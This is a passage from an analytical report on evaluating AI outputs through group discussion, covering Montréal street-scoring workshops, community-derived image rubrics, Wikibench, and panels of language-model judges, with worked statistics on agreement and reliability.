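Shared understanding is the most welcome explanation. Mushkani and colleagues report that discussion settled some disputes about facts, such as whether a street had ramps. At Place d'Armes, a square in the old city, wheelchair users gave accessibility a 1 because of frequent obstructions at the kerb, while others scored it higher. Someone who walks everywhere can easily overlook a kerb, and has good reason to lower their score once a wheelchair user points it out.

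The rise could also come from conformity, where people accept a score they don't believe in because they want to be polite, finish on time or avoid being the only one to disagree. Street Review can't rule this out because each group had to produce a shared score, and the published procedure doesn't include a private score afterwards.

There is also a duller explanation that requires no discussion at all. A group's score draws on several people's views, so their individual quirks partly cancel out. Scores from different groups will therefore resemble one another more than scores from different individuals do. If r is the intraclass correlation between individuals, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the correlation between the averages of groups of k people:

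R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0.30 (an invented figure) and each group has four members, R is 1.2 / 1.9, or 0.63, so agreement would more than double without any discussion. Street Review's individual figures compare 12 people, while its group figures appear to compare three shared scores. Averaging therefore probably accounts for some of the rise and could account for all of it.

The researchers could check this with their existing scores. They would average the private scores within each focus group, calculate how well the three averages agree, and see whether the shared scores agree any better. Discussion would be needed to explain only the additional agreement among the shared scores.

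Distinguishing understanding from conformity takes more evidence:

| Evidence | If people understood more | If people gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Private scores some days later | Stay close to the shared score | Drift back towards the first scores |
| New streets, scored alone | People who took part in a discussion agree more than people who didn't | Discussion makes no difference |
| The transcript | People name something they had missed | People agree without giving a reason |

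The delay in the first row matters because, in the study of Austria's employment algorithm, two retired people who gave in to the group during the discussion also voted with it in the private ballot immediately afterwards.

In a ranking task in Street Review, seventeen people each put seven images in order on 12 criteria. Their agreement about which streets were inclusive or practical was near zero or negative. Mushkani and Koseki describe a ranking task as the last stage of the focus-group sessions. If the same people had just agreed on shared scores for inclusivity, that agreement did not carry over to their individual rankings.

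But only 12 people attended the sessions, so at least five of the 17 had not taken part in the discussions. Ranking also tests agreement more strictly than scoring on a four-point scale, which can make people look more united than they are. Two people who would both give two streets a 3 still have to rank one of them first, and they may choose differently.

### Why did people agree less about inclusivity?

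Mushkani's explanation is that people can see most of what makes a street attractive, such as greenery and clean pavements, but a photograph doesn't show whether the police harass people there. Poor photographs increased disagreement, but people still disagreed about inclusivity when the pictures were clear, so image quality isn't the whole reason.

A later benchmark, *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (Mushkani, 2025), compared seven AI models with 12 people who had filled in forms about 100 Montréal scenes, half of them synthetic. Here too, the models matched people better on visible properties than on subjective impressions. They also scored higher where people agreed more with one another.

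The intraclass correlation may exaggerate the gap between the two criteria. It is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the streets, so it falls when the streets are similar. Suppose people disagree equally about both criteria, with a variance of 0.25. If the streets' aesthetics have a variance of 0.5, the correlation is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 0.67. If their inclusivity has a variance of only 0.1, the correlation is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.25), or 0.29. Researchers should therefore also report how many points apart people's scores for the same street were.

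Aesthetics scores also depend on more than appearance. Mushkani and colleagues report that LGBTQIA2+ participants gave one street a 1 for aesthetics because they were concerned about safety and whether its symbols included them. These participants often liked flags and lively streets, while older people tended to give the same places lower scores because of noise and crowding. Both groups can be right about how welcome they would feel. A shared score of 2 or 3 wouldn't reflect either group's experience, so a city would learn more from two separate scores.

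### When people can't choose between two images

In *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, Mushkani (2026) describes how researchers adjusted an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to fit the preferences of people from Montréal's community organisations. Twenty-five residents then made 2,100 comparisons between pictures of public spaces from the adjusted and original versions. They preferred the adjusted version 700 times and the original 300 times, and chose "neutral" 1,100 times (52.4%).

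The paper calls this event a workshop but describes no discussion, so the results can't show whether talking would have reduced the neutral share.

The adjusted version won 70% of the comparisons in which people had a preference, but only 33.3% of all comparisons. A developer who reported only the 70% figure would hide the fact that the most common response was no preference.

The paper gives a 95% interval of 50.2% to 54.5% for the neutral share, which is probably too narrow. The paper treats the 2,100 comparisons as independent, but each resident made 84 on average, and some people may choose "neutral" more readily than others. If such differences between people accounted for just 5% of the variation, the margin of error would be about 4.9 percentage points instead of 2.1. All three counts are exact hundreds, so they may be rounded.

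"Neutral" could mean that the pictures were equally good, that they didn't show enough, or that the resident was torn. Mushkani found neutral answers more common when two pictures looked alike, when the prompt was vague, or when a criterion needed context that the picture lacked. Three separate buttons would distinguish these cases with less effort than a meeting. Discussion would be most useful for residents who were torn, since better pictures or prompts might help the others.

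### Would another group reach the same verdict?

A group's verdict can change from one group to the next simply because different people are in the room. Suppose 60% of all users think the bereavement-leave message is helpful, and an organiser picks five at random to vote on it. The table shows how often a majority of the five would approve, and how often two such panels would return the same verdict:

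| Users who approve | One panel approves | Two panels agree |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 57% |
| 80% | 94% | 89% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

These figures assume that panel members don't influence each other. So even if both discussions were perfectly fair, two panels would reach opposite verdicts 43% of the time on a closely divided question. A developer could learn very little from one panel's verdict about what the next would decide.

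Discussion can hide this problem. When 60% of users approve, 58% of five-person panels start with a three-to-two split. If the two dissenters then give way, the organiser records a unanimous verdict, although a different panel could easily have been unanimous the other way. As Navajas and colleagues found with factual estimates, discussion can bring the members of each group closer together while moving the groups further apart.

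The natural remedy is to run several groups in parallel, so the organiser can see whether the verdict depends on who was invited. This differs from the benefit for factual estimates, where errors can cancel out, because a value judgement has no error to cancel. Street Review's three groups are a start, but three verdicts give only a rough idea of how much a fourth might differ.

Parallel groups are also a slow way to count opinions. If three panels of five people reach a verdict of "helpful" and two reach "unhelpful", the 25 members' private votes would show the division more precisely. The panels are worth the extra time when an organiser wants to know whether the same argument changes minds in different groups.

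Repeating a session with the same people would show whether the verdict depends on chance events such as who speaks first. But participants may remember what they decided. An organiser could reduce this problem by waiting several weeks and mixing the old outputs with new ones.

### Who moves the group?

Group polarization is the tendency of discussion to push a group further in the direction its members already leaned. If five people give the leave message 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, then spend ten minutes exchanging reasons to like it, they may settle on a 4. The result can look like careful agreement even though each person has heard mostly arguments for one side.

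Vivian Avenue's score moved in the opposite direction. The six pairs gave it inclusivity scores of 3.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 1.7 and 1.7, an average of 2.07, below the middle of the scale. Polarization would have pushed the shared score below that average, but it was 2.6. Only the LGBTQIA2+ pair had scored the street that high.

That doesn't show that the pair persuaded everyone else. There were three groups, so at least one met without either member of the pair. Mushkani and colleagues also chose the street to demonstrate an algorithm, and one street out of 20 can't show which way discussion usually moves people. Comparing private and shared scores on all 20 would be more informative. The comparison should use the scores themselves rather than a correlation, which would stay the same if every group raised every score by one point.

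The retired people in the Austrian study also moved towards a minority position. Schmude and colleagues report that one member triggered the decision by voicing the opinion that AI is inevitable, without making any argument about the algorithm. Another member said, "My daughter would say I shouldn't think so negatively, especially with AI." People can therefore conform to a minority as well as to a majority.

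In the same case, collecting the retired people's private votes before the discussion revealed that some of them switched, but didn't prevent it. Schmude and colleagues suggest that the group may have needed someone to argue the opposing view, and cite earlier research in which that role helped. They didn't try it themselves, and a person who has to object to everything may be easy to ignore.

A facilitator can influence a verdict without expressing an opinion. In Street Review, participants discussed whether each disagreement came from something people had observed or from a deeper difference in values. The researchers concluded that discussion resolved the factual disagreements but not those about values. This is plausible, but the exercise included that distinction from the start, and a facilitator with another theory might have found other categories.

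Lee and colleagues' discussion chatbot seemed to make groups agree more often without making them more accurate. On a question with no right answer, such as which paragraph was the most moving, the extra agreement could have been mistaken for success. Organisers can test for a facilitator's influence by giving the same outputs to groups with different facilitators, or to some groups with only written instructions. If the verdicts differ by facilitator, they partly reflect the facilitator's influence.

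### Whom can two people speak for?

The Montréal researchers contacted more than 100 community organisations. Thirty-five people expressed interest, 28 gave interviews, and 12 of those accepted an invitation to the focus groups. They focused on people often neglected in city planning and had no comparison group from the majority population.

Only two participants had mobility impairments. Their average inclusivity score was about 1.8, and the AI model used their scores to map how inclusive the whole city would seem to people like them. But according to Mushkani and Koseki, both were also older women, so their low scores might reflect disability, age, gender or a habit of scoring strictly. Two people are too few to tell which of these explains the scores, even when the model is applied to 45,000 photographs.

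Whether two people are enough depends on what they are claiming. One wheelchair user can establish that a particular kerb is impassable, because anyone can go and check. Two can describe what makes them feel unwelcome, and a planner should not ignore them. They can't show how common that feeling is among wheelchair users in Montréal, which would take a much larger sample. They also have no authority to accept a design on other people's behalf unless those people have chosen them to.

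In the leave example, the hospice volunteer can point out that the message includes an offer to take calls and explain why that would trouble a grieving person she has known. Her objection would not be enough for a developer to conclude that bereaved people in general reject the message, because she does not speak for all of them.

Legitimacy is separate from sample size. A decision is legitimate if the people it affects have good reason to accept it, even when they would have decided otherwise. Mushkani argues that residents need the power to make decisions at fixed points in a project, not just a chance to comment afterwards. Mushkani proposes standing panels of residents who could recommend pausing an AI system that a city uses, and a ban on cities presenting AI-generated images as evidence of public support.

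Mushkani's proposal leaves open whether such panels would stay representative and whether anyone would use the power to pause a system. But it does identify a real weakness in workshops run by developers. A discussion does little to make a company's decision legitimate if the company chooses the participants, the outputs and the questions, and is free to ignore the answers.

### Recording the disagreement that remains

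Mushkani's proposal includes a template for a disagreement log. For the leave message, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Issue | May a reply offer something the user didn't request? |
| Positions | Yes, if it is customary and easy to delete; no, if the user is vulnerable |
| Evidence | The offer to be reachable by phone |
| What remains unresolved | Whether the user can be expected to notice it |
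| Decision | Don't score unrequested offers automatically until more bereaved people have judged them |

The last row distinguishes the log from ordinary minutes. A disagreement limits what the developer may do with the score, and somebody must act to lift that limit. Under the same proposal, a city would mark each criterion as suitable for a benchmark, contested, or impossible to judge from the available material. It would report contested criteria separately for different groups of people instead of as one average.

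Mushkani and colleagues instead tried to preserve dissent with an algorithm that gives more weight to scores further from the current average, then calculates a new average. For Vivian Avenue, all six pairs started with a weight of 0.167. After one round, the LGBTQIA2+ pair had 0.333, the two pairs that gave 1.7 had 0.182 each, and the three pairs that gave 2.0 had 0.101 each. The average rose from 2.07 to 2.22, less than a third of the way to the 2.6 that people reached through discussion.

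The algorithm doesn't take into account why raters disagree. It would give extra weight to the volunteer's 2 for the leave message, which seems fair, but it would do the same for a rater who had misread the scale. A log takes longer to read, but a developer can use it to tell the two cases apart. Neither study shows that recording dissent leads to better decisions. Researchers could test this by giving some developers only the shared scores and others the log as well, then asking the original participants to judge each group's changes.

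### What does a workshop cost?

Twelve people each spent three hours in a session, for a total of 36 hours. That is 18 minutes of participants' time for each of the 120 images, which covered 12 private judgements, some discussion and three shared scores. For the image-generator project, Mushkani expected each separate comparison of two pictures on three criteria to take a person 15 to 30 seconds. At that rate, participants could make 36 to 72 such comparisons in the same 18 minutes.

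At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, the participants' time would cost $720, or $6 per image, while one separate comparison would cost between 8 and 17 cents. These figures are only a rough guide because the tasks aren't identical. They also leave out facilitators, transcription and analysis, which would make the workshop more expensive. Recruiting people who rarely answer online surveys is expensive for both methods.

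Online discussion is cheaper, but it still costs much more than having workers rate on their own. Schaekermann and colleagues paid a worker who completed every stage six times what they paid for the solitary stage, before any bonus.

Much of a workshop's value is in the reasons participants give, so scores per dollar isn't a fair measure of it. But organisers can save money by discussing only a few outputs and having people rate the rest separately.

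Some of the remedies take very little time. The Street Review participants could have privately rescored one image from each of the 20 streets a week later, which would have taken each person ten minutes at 30 seconds per image. The researchers could then have seen how many people still believed in the scores they had agreed to.

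## Can a workshop's findings become an automated test?

Workshop participants judge only the outputs that the organisers bring, so a developer who updates a model needs another workshop for the new version. A cheaper option is to turn the participants' reasons into a rubric and have a model judge apply it to new outputs. Johnson and colleagues tried this with AI-generated images of six objects that matter to three communities.

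### From conversation to rubric

The 27 participants were ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala, two states in southern India. Researchers who belonged to each community chose its objects:

| Community | Objects |
|---|---|
| Blind people in the UK | A guide cane, and a braille notetaker (an electronic device for reading and writing braille) |
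| Tamil Nadu | The pallanguzhi, a board game with pits and shells, and the mridangam, a two-headed drum |
| Kerala | The kasavu saree, which is off-white with a gold border, and the chundan vallam, a long racing boat |

In online sessions lasting 45 minutes to two hours, participants said whether each image was fit to show the public as a picture of the object, and why. The Indian participants met in groups of four or five and rated each image individually before discussing it. In the UK, each session had one blind participant and a partner of their choice, usually sighted, and the facilitator read out a description of every image. The UK rubrics therefore come mostly from separate conversations that the researchers compared afterwards, rather than from a discussion among blind people.

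The researchers turned the conversations into rubrics in five steps:

1. They sorted what people said into criteria, meaning visible features of the object, and justifications.
2. They dropped any criterion that participants strongly disagreed about or considered less essential.
3. They grouped the remaining criteria by the reason for including them.
4. They worded each criterion so that the answer is yes or no.
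5. They counted an image as appropriate only if it met every criterion.

Participants from Tamil Nadu explained that the leather straps along a mridangam are needed to tune it, so the straps became a criterion, with tuning as the justification. Two kinds of reason came up in all three communities: the object must look as if it would work, and nobody should confuse it with something more common. For instance, the cane rubric excludes wooden walking sticks because the people who use them are mostly sighted. The six rubrics have 48 criteria in total.

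### What GPT-4o got wrong

Johnson and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, write a rubric for each object. Its rubric for the braille notetaker required "a screen or output display for visual feedback", which is no use to a blind person. The participants' rubric ruled out devices shaped like laptops with electronic screens. GPT-4o also left out the black circle on each head of the mridangam, which gives the drum its tone, and required seven pits in each row of the pallanguzhi board, although participants said the number varies from five to seven. Its saree rubric was close to the participants' version but allowed silk as well as cotton.

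The researchers who compared the two sets of rubrics had written one of them. Still, anyone who uses a braille notetaker could confirm that requiring a screen is a mistake. A current model might make fewer such mistakes, and the researchers took only one rubric per object from GPT-4o.

A model can depict an object accurately and still not show it the way people want to see it. Real notetaker devices have either a QWERTY or a braille keyboard. The blind participants consistently preferred pictures with a braille keyboard, because it emphasises touch and fits their campaign for public investment in accessible technology. Oddly, the final rubric accepts either keyboard, so this preference doesn't affect the score.

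### Comparing the judge with a rule that rejects everything

To test the automated version, Johnson and colleagues generated 300 new images, 50 of each object, with five image models. The researcher who led the work on each rubric applied it by hand, and GPT-4o then applied it as a model judge. The judge's figures are averages over five runs.

The judge agreed with the researcher on 78% to 88% of the images, depending on the object, but high agreement is easy to reach because the researcher rejected most of the images. A rule that always answered "inappropriate" would agree with the researcher on every rejected image. For the notetaker, the researcher approved 8% of the images, so this rule would agree on 92%.

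| Object | Researcher approved | Judge approved | Judge's agreement | Agreement of always "inappropriate" | Judge's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% | 0.27 |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% | 0.14 |
| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% | 0.40 |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% | 0.57 |
| Chundan vallam | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% | 0 |

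The last two columns are calculated from the paper's rounded figures. The rule beats the judge on four objects, ties on the saree and loses only on the guide cane. Across all 300 images, it would be right 85% of the time, compared with 83% for the judge.

Such a rule would be useless because it would never find a good picture, whereas the judge does find some. Kappa is a fairer measure of the judge's ability, and by that measure the judge was reasonably good on canes and poor on pallanguzhi boards. The kappa of 0 for the boat is not very informative, because the researcher rejected every image and the judge had no good ones to find.

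A developer who used the judge to select pictures would want to know what share of the approved ones are good. The researcher approved four of the 50 notetaker images. In an average run, the judge approved 2.6 of those four and 7.8 of the other 46, so only about a quarter of its approvals were correct. That figure is very rough because the sample had only four good notetaker images. For the guide cane, about three-quarters of the judge's approvals were correct.

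The judge could also reject an image for the wrong reason, since one failed criterion is enough to reject it. One criterion for the notetaker is that the braille must have a valid arrangement of dots. The researcher passed 10% of the images on this criterion, and the judge passed 66%. They agreed on it for only 39% of the images, but on the final verdict for 82%.

Developers should also be able to use a rubric to find out what to fix. When the researchers applied the mridangam rubric by hand, they found that OpenAI's GPT Image-1 mostly failed by decorating the drum's body, while most of the other models never drew the black circles. A judge that can't recognise valid braille would mislead developers about what to fix, even when its verdicts were right.

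Some criteria are hard for anyone to apply to a picture. The mridangam's heads must be goat, cow or buffalo skin, and the pallanguzhi board must be teak. People who own these objects know what they are made of, but a photograph may not show it. The judge agreed with the researcher on 46% of the images for the skin and 56% for the teak. They agreed much more often on obvious features, such as whether a cane had white sections (98%).

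Johnson and colleagues wanted to know whether automation was feasible, and they didn't try to improve the judge by rewording the criteria. Better wording or a newer model might raise these figures. Any later test should still report the result for a rule that rejects everything, for comparison.

### Do the rubrics match what participants thought?

Even a judge that applied its rubric perfectly would be wrong wherever the rubric was wrong. To check the rubrics, Johnson and colleagues applied them by hand to the workshop images and compared the results with the participants' majority verdicts. The two agreed on 81% to 90% of the images, depending on the object.

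But the researchers had derived the rubrics from those same verdicts, so a good match was likely from the start. They acknowledge this and say a better test would use new images and new judgements from participants. New participants would be better still, because their judgements could show whether the rubrics hold for people who had no part in writing them.

The mridangam result is weaker than it looks for another reason. Participants approved two of the 16 workshop images and the rubric rejected all 16, so a rule that rejected every image would also have reached 88% agreement. The other five rubrics did better than that rule, most clearly for the saree, where the rubric reached 81% agreement and the rule would have reached 50%.

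For five of the six objects, the rubrics were also stricter than the participants. People from Kerala approved four of the 16 racing boats, and the rubric passed one. The gap arises partly because a single missing feature fails an image, and partly because the researchers counted "needs improvement" as approval from the Indian participants. So people from Kerala might have accepted some of the 50 new boats that the researcher rejected.

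The rubrics also can't show how divided people were, because they give each disputed image a yes or no. Participants disagreed with one another about a third of the workshop images, and about 63% of those showing pallanguzhi boards.

### The red tape on the cane

Participants disagreed about whether an image of a cane with red reflective tape represented a guide cane well, so the researchers left the tape out of the rubric. They had learned in the workshops that red tape often signals that the user is deaf as well as blind. Leaving it out was better than GPT-4o's solution of requiring a red band on every cane. But an image model could now put a red band on all its canes or none without changing its score.

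The people who disagreed about the tape attended separate sessions, so they could not discuss it with each other. If they had, they might have agreed on a conditional criterion, such as that red tape should appear only when the prompt mentions a deaf-blind person. Another option would be to use weights like those in MoReBench, so that a contested feature counts for a little instead of nothing.

The same procedure would remove the phone offer from a rubric for the bereavement-leave message, because the payroll clerk and the hospice volunteer disagree about it. The message would then get full marks for requesting the right days in a suitable tone, and a developer who saw only the score would not know that anyone had objected to the offer. Johnson and colleagues recognise that leaving out contested criteria risks repeating the dominant view.

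The rubrics also lost details that nobody disputed. A second researcher, who had not taken part in the workshops, applied each rubric to the same 300 images. For the guide cane, the two researchers agreed on only 64% of the images, less often than the model judge agreed with the first researcher. One cause was the requirement for white "sections", which the second researcher took to mean at least two.

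For the saree, the two researchers agreed only 58% of the time on whether an image met the criterion "must not contain heavy embellishments". The first remembered that participants had accepted woven patterns in the gold border and objected to decoration elsewhere, while the second had only the written criterion and allowed no decoration. Their final verdicts still matched on 94% of the saree images, presumably because most of the disputed images failed some other criterion. Johnson and colleagues suggest adding example images and guidance on borderline cases, which would preserve some of what the facilitator remembered.

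### Wikibench keeps the individual labels

A test can include contested cases if its designers store the disagreement alongside the agreed answer. Kuo, Kim and colleagues (2024) built Wikibench, a system that Wikipedia editors used to create a test for software that flags damaging edits. An editor reviewing a change labels it as damaging or not, and as made in good or bad faith, and can mark the label as low-confidence. Each change also has a "primary label", which is meant to represent the group's view. It starts as the first editor's label, and anyone can then change it or discuss it on a public page. The system doesn't count votes because, under Wikipedia's rules, polling is no substitute for discussion.

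Discussion therefore comes after the individual judgements and before the final answer key, and the dataset keeps both. Like Chen and Zhang, Kuo and colleagues use raters' confidence to separate ambiguous cases from real differences of opinion. In one case, editors disagreed confidently about an edit that split a link in two. Some called it damaging because it broke a style guideline, and others replied that it made the text easier to read and that the guideline wasn't mandatory.

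Twelve editors used the system for a week, producing a dataset of 757 changes. Two or more people labelled only 57% of these, so the "agreed" label on each of the others is one person's judgement.

To check the primary labels, Kuo and colleagues compared them with labels that single editors had given 90 changes in an earlier project. The two sets differed on 33 changes. Five other editors discussed those 33 without seeing either set of labels, and their conclusions tended to match the primary labels. This supports the method, but each earlier label came from one person, so the improvement could be due to having more people rather than to discussion. The check also can't detect mistakes that both sets share.

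The dataset reversed an earlier ranking of two models. ORES, an older system, had an AUC of 0.84 at detecting damaging changes, and its intended replacement, Revert-Risk, had 0.79. Revert-Risk's developers had found the opposite when they tested how well both models predicted which changes other editors had undone. But editors undo changes for many reasons. In one case, a vandal kept undoing an editor's repair of the vandalism, and Revert-Risk flagged the repair as a problem. ORES was trained on editors' labels and Revert-Risk on records of undone changes, so each did better on the kind of data it was trained on. The choice between them depends on whether the community wants to detect damaging changes or changes likely to be undone.

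An AUC based on the primary labels treats the disputed link like obvious vandalism, but a developer could calculate a second score for only the changes on which everybody agreed. Johnson and colleagues' final rubrics don't allow this second calculation. To find out why a change was disputed, a developer has to read the editors' arguments on the discussion pages.

### A scorer without a rubric

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* used no written criteria and instead trained a separate model for each of three disability communities to predict how that community's representative would rate an image.

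Discussion comes at the start of this process. The Kenyan organisation for blind people spent three months choosing its photographs. It held a workshop with 16 people, then visited schools, and consulted more than 50 members in total. The representative then rated AI images alone, and the model learned from those ratings.

The researchers tested the scorers on 90 to 120 new images per community, using Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, tau is the share of image pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Random scoring would produce a tau of 0.

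| Community | Trained scorer | LLaVAScore | Pairs the trained scorer orders correctly, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind people, Kenya | 0.22 | 0.15 | 61% |
| People of short stature, Kenya | 0.35 | 0.20 | 68% |
| People with dwarfism, US | 0.50 | 0.34 | 75% |

LLaVAScore, an existing measure of how well an image matches its prompt, was the strongest alternative overall. The trained scorers did better than LLaVAScore in every community, but the differences were not significant after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons. The trained scorers did significantly better than the same model without the training, which was no better than chance.

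The scorers were more impressive as filters. The untrained model let through at least 95% of the images that representatives had rated as poor. The trained scorers let through 20% to 50% of those images and kept 69% to 90% of the good ones.

One reason for the modest agreement is that the ratings were not very stable. The representative of the blind community rated some of the images again six months later, and the weighted kappa between the two sets of ratings was 0.54. Weighted kappa penalises large differences more than small ones. In several cases, the representative lowered a score after noticing a fault, such as a blindfold on a blind person. The scorer had therefore learned from some ratings that the representative would no longer give.

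An overall rating can balance one fault against another, but Johnson and colleagues' rubrics cannot. The Kenyan representative would give a high rating to a respectful picture of a blind student using a braille device in a mixed classroom, even if the device looked slightly wrong. An image of a notetaker with invalid braille fails the UK rubric. Both approaches are reasonable for their purposes, since the UK participants were judging the object, not the scene. But a developer who gets a predicted 2 from the scorer doesn't learn what is wrong with the image or whether community members would disagree about it.

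### Who chooses the criteria?

Even if experts agree on a list of criteria, developers may not use all of it. Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *MultEval*, interviewed ten people who had worked in teams evaluating language models. One described a project team that ignored some of the stated requirements and "just picked some that they think the LLM could correctly do". A team that chose criteria this way for the braille notetaker would drop valid braille first because the judge was so bad at checking it, even though nobody can read invalid braille.

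Chiang and colleagues built a tool that makes such decisions visible. Each team member can rewrite a criterion in private and immediately see how the judge's verdicts on sample replies change. They then propose the new wording to the team, with examples. Colleagues comment and vote, and an administrator accepts or rejects the proposal. The team therefore discusses the criteria while writing them.

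The tool also predicts whether a disagreement is about meaning, expectations of how a criterion will work, information, goals or taste. This is difficult even for people, and when two of the researchers separately classified 40 invented proposals, their agreement on three of the five kinds of disagreement was close to chance. They then settled on labels through discussion, but the software's agreement with those labels was only 0.23 to 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A team can use the prediction to start a conversation, but shouldn't record it as the cause of the dispute.

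In a trial, four teaching experts on a video call had 30 minutes to write criteria for a chatbot that advises instructors. They spent the first ten minutes merging their own lists by talking, and the administrator then accepted proposals without reviewing them. One member suspected that small changes in wording made no difference to the automated judge, but the team didn't have time to check. The trial therefore shows that experts can agree on written criteria, but not that the judge will score replies as they would. Szymanski and colleagues' workshops with teaching experts left the same question open.

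The tool saves the history of each criterion, but a judge's "pass" doesn't show whether the team was unanimous or an administrator overruled three colleagues. Developers who publish scores from such a judge could publish the history too.

### Why journalists wanted a cookbook

Sometimes the discussion shows that people don't want a single test. Li, Hagar and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks*, observed a one-day workshop on evaluating AI for journalism. In small groups, the 23 participants, most from newsrooms, discussed six uses of AI, such as summarising and fact-checking, and six values, such as accuracy and transparency.

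Workshop participants found it hard to define a good output without knowing its purpose. A summary for readers should be engaging and the right length, but one for a reporter's own research needs unbiased content and clear sources. Some participants would accept lower accuracy from an internal tool than from one whose output the public sees. Values also conflicted, since publishing faster can leave less time for checking.

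Some participants still wanted a standard benchmark to help them decide whether to adopt a new model. Many preferred a "cookbook" that each newsroom could adapt. Li and colleagues built a prototype cookbook of three computer notebooks, which combine explanations with working code. Each notebook tests how well models extract information from the documents behind a published story, such as one about banned goods on Amazon. A newsroom can replace the documents, the instructions to the model or the scoring rule with its own.

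This leaves the contested choices to the people who will use the results. But two newsrooms that change the scoring rule in different ways can no longer compare their scores. The prototype also covers only one of the six uses. Outputs from that use rarely go straight to readers, so the prototype doesn't address the difference between internal and public work that participants had stressed.

Data was another obstacle. Several news organisations were willing to share internal material for research, but none would allow its release in a public benchmark. Li and colleagues therefore had to use published datasets, which may already be in models' training data.

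One of these datasets includes entries that the human coders marked "unsure". Li and colleagues kept them in the answer key and checked how models responded to the same entries. Designers of other tests could do this with little extra work by giving raters an "unsure" option and keeping those ratings in the answer key.

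## Can language models replace the people in the discussion?

Researchers can use a rubric to apply a workshop's conclusions automatically. Some have also tried to automate the discussion, by having several language models judge an output, read one another's reasons and revise their verdicts. These panels can find errors that a single model judge misses, but they poorly predict how a group of people would agree or disagree.

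### How a panel of model judges works

The idea of replacing the people with language models goes back to *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Good human evaluation often involves several annotators working together, so *ChatEval* used a team of models that debated the quality of a text. The models needed different role descriptions, because giving them all the same one could make the results worse.

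Most later panels have four stages:

1. **Separate verdicts.** Each model judges the output alone and gives its reasons.
2. **Exchange.** The models read one another's verdicts and arguments.
3. **Revision.** Each model keeps or changes its verdict, sometimes over several rounds.
4. **Final verdict.** The panel reports its consensus, or another model decides.

*CollabEval* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses four models and stops the discussion as soon as they agree. If they still disagree after three rounds, or their verdicts have stopped changing, a stronger model decides from the whole record. If this panel were asked whether the bereavement-leave message makes an offer that the man didn't request, it would stop at once whether all four models identified the phone offer or all four missed it.

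The panel's measured gains were small. On 1,000 pairs of chatbot replies, the panel matched people's preferences 60.2% of the time, compared with 59.7% for the best single judge. On another 1,000 pairs, the figures were 51.5% and 50.5%. These leads of five and ten pairs could easily be due to chance. When scoring news summaries, the panel did slightly better than the single judges on three qualities but worse than one of them on consistency (48.2% against 55.9%). More rounds of discussion didn't help much either. Accuracy on relevance was 49.4% after one round, 49.5% after two and 48.5% after three. The comparison also leaves out the stronger final judge working alone, so even the small gains may not come from discussion.

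In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) report much larger gains on a different task, which is to find the faulty steps in long solutions to competition mathematics problems. Each juror first works alone and lists the faults, with an explanation and a quotation for each. A moderator, which is also a language model, then chooses who speaks next and asks that juror to defend or concede a particular point. It ends the discussion when a full round produces no new argument. The moderator sees what the jurors write but not the problem or the solution, because Wang and colleagues wanted to stop it from forming its own opinion and ignoring jurors who disagreed. They didn't test whether this precaution works.

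The main score, balanced F1, is high only if a judge both finds the faulty steps and accepts the sound ones. On 200 solutions that people had labelled step by step, a jury of five small and medium-sized open models scored 80.8, while its best member scored 65.4 alone. A jury of five large open models scored 80.2, against 69.4 for its best member. Adding weaker jurors to GPT-5.4, a very strong judge, raised the score only from 83.9 to 84.4.

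Most of the gain came from having several jurors, not from their discussion. Wang and colleagues also tried combining every fault that any juror had listed, without discussion, which captured most of the improvement and beat discussion for two of the six juries. A majority vote scored roughly 9 to 26 points below the verdict reached by discussion because jurors rarely flagged the same steps. Majority voting counts a juror who overlooked a fault as having judged the step sound, so it would count the teacher who missed the phone offer as having read it and approved.

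Discussion combines the separate lists into one without duplicates or contradictions, though the scores don't measure how useful that list is. Discussion can also be cheap. Three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 82.3 after discussion and cost $12.35 for all 200 solutions, while Claude Opus 4.6, working alone, scored 73.7 and cost $79.13.

### Does discussion beat a simpler method?

In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) adapted the procedure that Navajas and colleagues had used with people in Buenos Aires. Three small models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, first answered alone. They then exchanged messages of about seven words in a simulated chat room, with up to ten rounds to agree.

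The models estimated the number of disks in a jar, rated papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, looked for sabotage in records of an AI agent's work, and forecast the 2026 football World Cup. On all four tasks, a group's agreed answer was on average more accurate than the mean of its members' first answers. The sabotage result covers only the 25 records that contained sabotage, because the models rarely suspected the harmless ones. The groups' football forecasts were about as accurate as the prices on a betting market, even though the models had no news from the year before the tournament. The typical error on the jars fell modestly, from a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.5, calculated from the paper's squared errors.

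Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found that groups of three copies of the same model gained nothing from talking on either of the two tasks where they tried it. This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, whose jury of three copies of gpt-oss-120b scored 13 points above the best of the three. But Wang's team compared the jury with a single copy, whereas Barrera-Lemarchand's team compared each group with the average of its three copies. The tasks also differ. Copies of a model can find different faults in a long solution, so combining their lists helps, but copies guessing a number probably share a bias that talking won't remove.

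The best single model also beat the mixed groups on three of the four tasks. Google's model was best on the jar and football tasks, and Anthropic's was best on the papers. But Google's model was the least accurate at detecting sabotage, so a model's success on one task is a poor reason to trust it on another. An evaluator who has some items with known answers can use them to find the best model for the task and then use that model alone, but a mixed group is safer if no such items are available.

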